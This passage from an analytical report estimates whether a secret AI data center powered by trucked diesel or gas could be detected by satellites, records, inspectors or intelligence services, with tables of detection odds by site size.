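Parked trucks are a better target. Grafe and colleagues trained a detector to map truck parking along Germany's highways, using boxes that rotate to fit vehicles parked at an angle. A similar detector could look for rows of CNG trailers. But Grafe and colleagues warn that models trained on images of cities often do worse in the countryside, so researchers would have to test the detector on remote industrial sites before relying on it.

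### Telling a data center from a mine or a depot

Seeing tankers at a site is not enough to show that their fuel powers AI computing. The Federation of American Scientists considers vehicles at a working data center a weak indicator of activity. It also says a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

Several kinds of site have similar traffic:

| Site | Why it looks similar | What could distinguish it |
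|---|---|---|
| Drilling pad | Diesel tankers or CNG trailers, generators | The rig leaves after weeks or months |
| Mine or quarry | Diesel tanks, trucks at all hours, sometimes a power plant | A pit, waste heaps and very large haul trucks |
| Fuel depot | Large tanks and a constant stream of tankers | Full tankers leave, and there is little waste heat |
| Port | Tanks, rail sidings, heavy traffic | Ships, cranes and stacks of containers |
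| Asphalt plant | Tankers, tanks and hot exhaust | Piles of stone, dump trucks and often a winter shutdown |

Repeated images would rule out many of these. Heat would also help distinguish a data center from a fuel depot, which only stores its fuel. A 100 MW site with average diesel engines burns fuel at a rate of about 308 MW, and nearly all of that energy ends up as heat in the air or in nearby water. The Federation of American Scientists suggests studying data centers with thermal satellites such as SatVu's HotSat-2.

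The number of false leads would depend on how many ordinary sites the first, automatic search ruled out. The United States has roughly 13,000 mines and quarries, 3,500 asphalt plants and 1,300 fuel terminals. With ports, drilling rigs and large truck stops, there are around 20,000 places where frequent heavy trucks are normal. Ruling out 95% of them would leave 1,000 false leads, and ruling out 99% would leave 200. If there were one hidden data center in the country, the chance that any particular lead was the right one would be about 0.1% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

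A government could afford to check these leads. Recent sharp images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At $1,000 an image, ten images of each site would cost $10 million for 1,000 leads or $2 million for 200. Analysts could quickly rule out most sites, which might leave a few dozen to visit. The initial search would cost more. At $15 per square kilometer, the low end of the federation's range, one set of images of the contiguous United States would cost about $120 million.

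Those last few dozen sites are the main difficulty in a country that refuses inspections. Some might be data centers with a legal purpose, such as cryptocurrency mining. These mines also need buildings full of computers and large cooling systems, and some generate their own power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an EIA count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a total capacity of 10,275 MW and up to 500 MW at a single site.

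### What Epoch AI's mapping shows

Epoch AI's survey is the best public test of how to confirm a suspected data center. As of December 3, 2026, its map covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true figure could be from 30% to 79%. The estimate was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The unmapped capacity isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, and says smaller ones could add up to a lot of computing.

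The researchers usually learn of a site from a news story, a company announcement or a database, and then look for it in satellite images. After The New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, they searched images of Madison County, found newly cleared land and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found data centers by accident, such as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio.

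Epoch AI tells data centers from warehouses and factories by looking for a combination of cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A site that generates its power from trucked or railed fuel might have no grid substation, but it would have fuel tanks, unloading bays, and far more generating equipment than a warehouse. It would also still need to cool its chips. Wasil and colleagues mention that an operator could try to hide the cooling by pumping the heat into a large body of water, but few sites have a suitable lake or coast.

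Cooling equipment also gives an idea of the site's size. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, and thinks its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site with 100 MW of computing equipment, that means an estimate between about 71 and 140 MW. Confusing types of cooler can produce a much larger error. Epoch AI first estimated a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1,500 MW because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

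Counting tankers could provide a second estimate. Ten images of the 100 MW diesel site taken at random times would show about ten tankers in total, but chance could easily change that number by a third. The analyst would also have to guess how long each tanker stayed. The estimate would be too rough to measure computing, but it could show that the generators were running regularly, not just during power cuts.

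Researchers disagree about whether satellites can find data centers without a tip. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW, citing a computer program that recognized every data center above that size in its test but missed all four smaller ones. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it may be impossible to find even very large data centers without a tip, because the buildings can look too generic. The program's test doesn't settle the disagreement, because recognizing known data centers is little evidence of how many other buildings it would wrongly flag. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that they rely on one analysis. Epoch AI's experience fits the federation's view better, because most of its discoveries began with published information that the operator of a secret site would try to suppress.

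Construction may reveal a secret site before the first tanker arrives. At a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, free Sentinel-2 images showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground the day before the developer announced that work had begun. An operator who moved into an existing factory would avoid most of this construction, and the traffic counts would include the factory's own trucks.

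Even when a site is known to be a data center, Epoch AI often can't tell who is using it or how much of it they use, because the rental agreements are private. Satellite images can't show what the chips are computing either, so establishing who is using the site and for what would ultimately take an inspection or an informant.

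## Could the whole operation go unnoticed?

The case for catching a hidden data center by its fuel has four premises:

1. A large off-pipeline load needs frequent deliveries for months.
2. Those deliveries leave visible traffic, storage or records.
3. Someone who can act on that evidence is looking for it.
4. That observer can tell AI computing from other uses of the fuel.

Investigators would catch a site only if all four conditions held. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, they would catch it only 41% of the time. In practice the chances are linked. A bigger load means more trucks, more storage and more reason to look, so the size of the site matters most.

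### What counts as unnoticed

Neighbors can watch tankers pass for years without learning what the fuel is for, so "unnoticed" has to mean something different for each observer.

| Observer | The operation goes unnoticed if |
|---|---|
| The public | Nobody outside it publicly identifies the site as a possible secret data center |
| A domestic regulator | No agency with legal powers sends someone to look inside |
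| A treaty inspectorate | Inspectors never gather enough evidence to justify asking for a visit |
| A foreign intelligence service | Its analysts never become confident enough for their government to act, in public or in private |

One operation can pass some of these tests and fail others. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and stayed secret from the American public until August 1945, but Soviet spies were sending its research to Moscow before then.

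Parshall assumes the operation also has to stay hidden for two years, based on an estimate of the longest training run worth starting. A developer who starts later has cheaper hardware, better methods and a bigger budget, and can overtake someone whose run takes too long. The longest worthwhile run, in years, is 1 divided by the sum of the yearly growth rates of all three. If a treaty slowed progress, the rates might add up to about 0.49, which gives 740 days. At today's rates, the limit is about four and a half months.

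How reliable detection has to be depends on what the evader stands to win. In the model Parshall uses, a rational evader goes ahead only if:

chance of getting caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If a government would gain as much from a secret operation as it would lose by being caught, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the penalty, inspectors need a 90% chance of detecting the operation. A government that expected a secret AI model to give it a decisive advantage would be very hard to deter.

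### More efficient chips and methods

A site needs fewer tankers if the operator can do the same computing with less power. If chips become 1.6 times as efficient each year, the rate mentioned earlier, work that takes 100 MW today would take 39 MW in two years and 15 MW in four. Deliveries would fall from 23 a day to nine, and then to three or four.

But the operator needs new chips to get those savings. Koopmanschap and Barten think an agreement could track every new AI chip from the factory, because so few companies can make them. A hidden site would then have to rely mostly on chips its owner got before the agreement began, and these would not become more efficient. The most efficient new servers also need liquid cooling, and Parshall points out that this is specialized equipment.

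Better training methods are a more serious problem, because an operator can apply them to old chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The treaty scenario behind Parshall's two-year window assumes slower progress, about 1.5-fold a year. Even so, a model that takes 100 MW to train when the agreement starts would take 44 MW two years later and 20 MW after four years. Supplying 20 MW would take four to five tankers a day. Fuel deliveries therefore become weaker evidence over time if the aim is to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability.

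Short runs can also be done without months of deliveries. A run that just exceeded the draft treaty's limit would use less diesel than a 100 MW site burns in a day. The argument also applies only to sites that haul in their fuel, so finding no tankers rules out only one kind of hidden data center.

### Host sites and the five-times rule

A host site is an existing industrial or military site whose own fuel use could mask that of a data center. Parshall's rule for electricity is that the host's average load must be at least five times the hidden load, or the addition would be noticeable. By this rule, about fifty industrial sites in the United States (refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills, smelters and semiconductor factories) could hide 20,000 H100s drawing roughly 30 MW. Fewer than 1,000 sites could hide 2,048 H100s, which draw 3.3 MW. Parshall leaves out existing data centers and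 cryptocurrency mines, assuming that a treaty would make their owners declare them.

The same rule can be applied to diesel. There is no ready count of sites by how much fuel they haul, so the last column gives examples.

| Hidden load | Its diesel (gallons a day) | Diesel the host must already use (gallons a day) | Host's own tankers a day | Sites that might be large enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
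| 5 MW | 9,200 | 46,000 | 6 | Large remote mines, some military bases |
| 50 MW | 92,000 | 459,000 | 57 | A few diesel power stations and perhaps the world's largest mining complexes |
| 100 MW | 184,000 | 918,000 | 115 | Very large oil-fired power stations, which usually get their fuel by ship or pipeline |
| 500 MW | 918,000 | 4.6 million | 574 | Probably none |

Mines are the obvious cover, but most use too little fuel to hide an AI data center's supply. If the Diavik diamond mine had emptied its 80 million liters of storage once a year, it would have used about 58,000 gallons a day, enough to mask about 6 MW. The largest mining trucks each burn very roughly 1,000 gallons a day, so a mine with 100 of them could mask about 11 MW.

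Military bases have similar limits. A base that used 1% of all the fuel the US military buys could mask about 10 MW. It would need to use 10% of that fuel to mask 100 MW, and about half to mask 500 MW.

Power stations that burn trucked diesel come closest to masking fuel deliveries to a 50 MW data center. South Africa's Ankerlig station would use about 495,000 gallons on a day when it ran for four hours, which could mask deliveries to a 54 MW data center. But Ankerlig runs irregularly, and the data center's tankers would keep arriving during the weeks when the station was idle.

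Requiring a host to use five times as much fuel as the data center is a judgment, and it may be too strict. A mine's diesel use can vary a lot from month to month, and an investigator has no meter for it as accurate as an electric utility's. If the host only had to use twice as much fuel as the data center, a 100 MW site would still need a host that burned 367,000 gallons a day, nearly four times as much as the mine with 100 trucks.

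Even if a mine's fuel deliveries masked the data center's, other evidence would remain. A mine burns most of its diesel in trucks spread across a pit, while a data center burns it in rows of generators and gives off nearly all the heat in one place. An analyst who could not tell the two sets of tankers apart might still ask why the mine had 100 MW of new engines and cooling equipment.

The best hosts may not haul fuel at all, so there would be no tanker traffic to find. About half of Parshall's fifty sites generate their own power, and a refinery could run a data center on fuel it makes itself. The site would then have to sell less electricity or make less of its product. Parshall argues that neither change is easy to hide in the United States, because grid operators meter electricity sales, power plants report their generation every month, and production and emissions statistics record output.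 A foreign investigator could not rely on those statistics in a country where the government controls them.

### Many small sites in place of one

An operator could also spread the computing over many sites. AI chips in a training run normally sit together because they exchange data constantly. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model and sends updates to the others only occasionally, so ordinary internet connections may be fast enough.

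*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) by distributing the work across continents. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, trained at a single site or a few by 2024, had 405 billion. The paper warns that if distributed training keeps scaling up, large training runs may become physically undetectable within a decade.

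Scher and Thiergart give the example of splitting a training run across twenty data centers with 5,000 H100s each, instead of using one with 100,000. Even if this made the run 30% more expensive, they think a government could easily afford it. Each site would need about 6 MW, which would take ten diesel tankers a week to supply, compared with the 17 or 18 a large highway truck stop receives.

Splitting doesn't reduce the total amount of fuel. The twenty sites would still receive about 28 tankers a day between them, and perhaps 36 if the extra cost came from running more chips. It also gives investigators twenty chances to find something:

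chance of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − chance of finding each)^number of sites

If an operator split a 100 MW site into twenty smaller ones, each with a 5% chance of discovery, investigators would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. At 10% each, the chance would be 88%. If the single large site had a 60% chance of discovery, splitting it would help the operator only if each small site had less than about a 4.5% chance.

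That condition is plausible for sites as inconspicuous as truck stops. The formula also assumes that each site's chance of being discovered is independent of the others', which is unrealistic. One arrest or one supplier's records could expose the whole network, but a disguise that works at one site will probably work at the rest.

Random inspections become more useful as the number of hidden sites grows. Parshall estimates that a training run of 10^27 operations using grid power would need twelve sites with 2,048 H100s each, and that 77 random inspections of possible hosts each year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those sites within two years. A run one-tenth that size would need only one site, and inspectors would have to make 329 visits a year for the same chance of finding it.

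If twenty hidden sites using hauled fuel were among the roughly 20,000 American places where frequent heavy trucks are normal, about 2,800 random visits would give a 95% chance of reaching at least one. If there were only one hidden site, the same chance would take 19,000 visits. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The main weakness of this estimate is that a site receiving only ten tankers a week might not be among the 20,000.

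Each extra site also needs people. Parshall estimates about one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips, so a site with 5,000 chips would need a technician nearly every day. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programs and the tracking of chips from the factory onward can still work when an operator spreads the computing over small clusters. Both look more promising than tracking fuel for finding sites of this size.

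### State secrecy and underground sites

A government can withhold its records, order its drivers not to talk and close the roads around a site, but it cannot stop foreign satellites from photographing the area.

Heavy secrecy can also attract attention. Teague and colleagues point out that a state would arouse suspicion if it guarded an underwater data center with exclusion zones or refused to let others monitor its coast. This applies less well on land, where governments already close off many military bases. An intelligence service would learn very little from seeing one more guarded gate at an old base.

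Insiders are a greater risk. A 100 MW site with a fuel terminal 100 miles away needs at least 16 drivers, along with technicians, mechanics, guards and AI researchers. Suppose 100 people knew enough to expose it. If each had a 0.5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would talk within two years is 63%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it is 18%. Nobody knows the right figure, and it probably varies greatly between countries. A driver adds less risk than the average insider, because drivers can deliver diesel without learning what it powers.

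Teague and colleagues consider underground and industrially disguised data centers easier to hide than underwater ones. Technicians can easily reach servers in a mine or an excavated cavity, and builders can pass off the construction as mining or civil works. A data center in an ordinary industrial building is even easier to hide, because equipment and staff arrive as they would at any factory. An underwater site needs specialized ships and pressure vessels that only a limited number of yards can make.

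This ranking is convincing for construction and maintenance, but hauled fuel makes the land routes harder than they look. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW, which would mean 34 to 46 diesel tankers arriving at the mine or factory each day. Under the five-times rule, the mine would already have to burn 1.4 to 1.8 million gallons a day. Underground generators would also need a lot of fresh air, and their exhaust and heat would have to come out somewhere. A disguised factory with a grid connection would avoid the tankers, but an electric utility would see its load.

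### Legitimate data centers that use trucked gas

鲍 notes that, until recently, trucked CNG served mostly mines, oil wells and other remote industrial sites. Now that Oracle and others use it for data centers, a line of gas trailers outside one has an innocent explanation.

The national press took more than a year to report on Oracle's deliveries in Utah, but publicity can come much sooner where people are already paying attention. Project Jupiter's pipeline had already caused a public fight, and Gentin covered the project's trucking plan before Oracle had decided on it.

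Under an international agreement, owners would declare every lawful AI data center, and inspectors could check whether each site that receives trucked gas is on the resulting list. This would be quick at present, because Certarus had signed six data center contracts by May 2026 and Stabilis has announced two. It would take longer if trucked gas became common, but inspectors would still need customer lists from only a small number of suppliers. Diesel would be much harder to check this way because it has many more suppliers.

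A declared data center could also be a host. One that used 135 MW could mask another 27 MW under the five-times rule, and the extra fuel deliveries would look like normal variation. Outside observers would be unlikely to spot this. Inspectors would have to count the chips, look for hidden rooms and put a trusted meter on the generators. This would be easier than searching a country because they would already know where to go.

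For now, no treaty inspectorate exists and few people are searching for undeclared compute. Even Epoch AI's survey may miss many sites below 100 MW, according to 404 Media. The argument from fuel is therefore a forecast of what a serious search could find, not evidence that someone would notice a secret site today.

### Whether fuel rules out 10,000 to 100,000 hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is actively concealing them, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They warn that it is very uncertain how much active concealment could achieve, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research doesn't cover.

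Fuel deliveries hardly affect this conclusion for sites at the lower end of the range. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs 10 to 20 MW, depending on the chips and cooling, which would take two to five tankers of diesel a day. One or two large truck stops receive about as much fuel, and a big mine might mask the deliveries.

Fuel deliveries would make the largest sites easier to detect. A site with 100,000 H100s needs 130 to 200 MW, or 30 to 46 tankers of diesel a day. A site on newer GB200 servers would need about 85 MW, or 20 tankers a day. Few host sites could hide even 20 tankers a day. An inspectorate that had checked satellite images, diesel wholesalers and large fuel stores without finding such a site could be fairly confident that none was running on trucked diesel. It could not rule out a site running on a reactor, a private gas supply or a secret grid connection.

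Fuel also limits what an operator could do with missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The AI Futures Project, a research group that has proposed an AI deal between the United States and China, is more optimistic, estimating that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

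The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million would be about 300,000 chips. If they drew as much power as H100s, they would need 400 to 600 MW, which would take 90 to 140 diesel tankers a day at a single site. The chip count alone would allow a secret cluster of that size, but trucked fuel would probably reveal it. To keep the cluster secret, the owner would have to split the chips among several sites, leave many of them switched off or find another source of power.

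### The size at which detection fails

To illustrate where fuel evidence fails, the next table shows how often an analyst would see deliveries at a site already on a list of suspects. It extends the earlier estimate for a 100 MW site to other sizes, again assuming that tankers arrive at random times and take an hour to unload in plain view.

| Load | Diesel tankers a day | Chance that one image shows a tanker | Chance that at least three of ten images do |
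|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | 1.1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 MW | 2.3 | 9% | 6% |
| 20 MW | 4.6 | 17% | 25% |
| 50 MW | 11 | 38% | 80% |
| 100 MW | 23 | 62% | 99% |
| 500 MW | 115 | 99% | Nearly 100% |

The chance of seeing a regular pattern rises steeply as a site's size increases from 10 to 50 MW. More images would help with small sites, but no one could afford to take hundreds of sharp pictures of every truck stop and quarry in a country.

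Data center buildings become harder to recognize at about the same size at which fuel deliveries become too rare to stand out, because smaller sites can use more ordinary cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building would look odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

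Official records are still useful for detecting somewhat smaller sites. A 5 MW diesel site with two days' fuel would store about 18,000 gallons, enough to require a spill-prevention plan and a chemical inventory in the United States, but thousands of businesses file the same forms. With modern engines, the site would emit about 32 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, well below the usual threshold for a federal air permit, though it might still need a state permit.

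Fuel deliveries alone are therefore unlikely to expose a site below about 10 MW. Between 10 and 50 MW, detection depends on the surroundings and whether anyone has a reason to look. Above 100 MW, a determined search would probably find a site running on trucked diesel, unless it had an exceptionally large host. Moving the diesel by rail raises these limits somewhat because deliveries are much less frequent, but the siding and tanks would be large and permanent.

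### Verdicts by size and observer

The last table assumes a single site without a host, running on trucked diesel for up to two years while an agreement is in force. "Noticed" means the observer has a better than even chance of passing the test set for it earlier. The regulator column covers a private operator, since a government does not have to hide from its own agencies. The inspectorate column covers a government that must admit inspectors when they have good evidence, and the intelligence column covers one that refuses all visits.

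These are judgments based on the numbers above. The intelligence column is the least certain, because agencies keep their abilities secret. The AI Futures Project's *additional research for plan a* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. A suitable host would make the 50 MW site harder for every observer to find. Splitting a 100 MW site into twenty 5 MW sites would give each observer twenty separate chances to find one, each with the odds given for a 5 MW site.

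| Load | Public | Domestic regulator | Treaty inspectorate | Foreign intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | Unnoticed. High confidence: eight tankers a week look like ordinary business | Unnoticed. Medium confidence: its paperwork resembles that of thousands of other sites | Unnoticed. High confidence: too many similar sites to check without a tip | Unnoticed. Medium confidence: only an informant or intercepted messages would be likely to reveal it |
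| 50 MW | Unnoticed. Medium confidence: neighbors see the tankers but can easily assume another purpose | Noticed. Medium confidence: running generators daily requires an air permit or breaks the law | Could go either way. Low confidence: regular deliveries are visible, but only to someone already watching the site | Could go either way. Low confidence: depends on whether the agency has a reason to look there |
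| 100 MW | Could go either way. Low confidence: 23 tankers a day stand out on a quiet road but not in an industrial area | Noticed. High confidence: fuel stores, emissions and purchases are all unusually large | Noticed. Medium confidence: few other sites combine this much fuel, heat and cooling | Noticed. Medium confidence: satellites can find the site, but proving that it runs AI is harder |
| 500 MW | Noticed. Medium confidence: outside analysts could spot a site this large even if local people could not speak | Noticed. High confidence: it needs 115 tankers a day and over 900,000 gallons of diesel | Noticed. High confidence: almost no ordinary site uses as much hauled fuel | Noticed. High confidence: its size would justify close study, although its exact use might stay uncertain |
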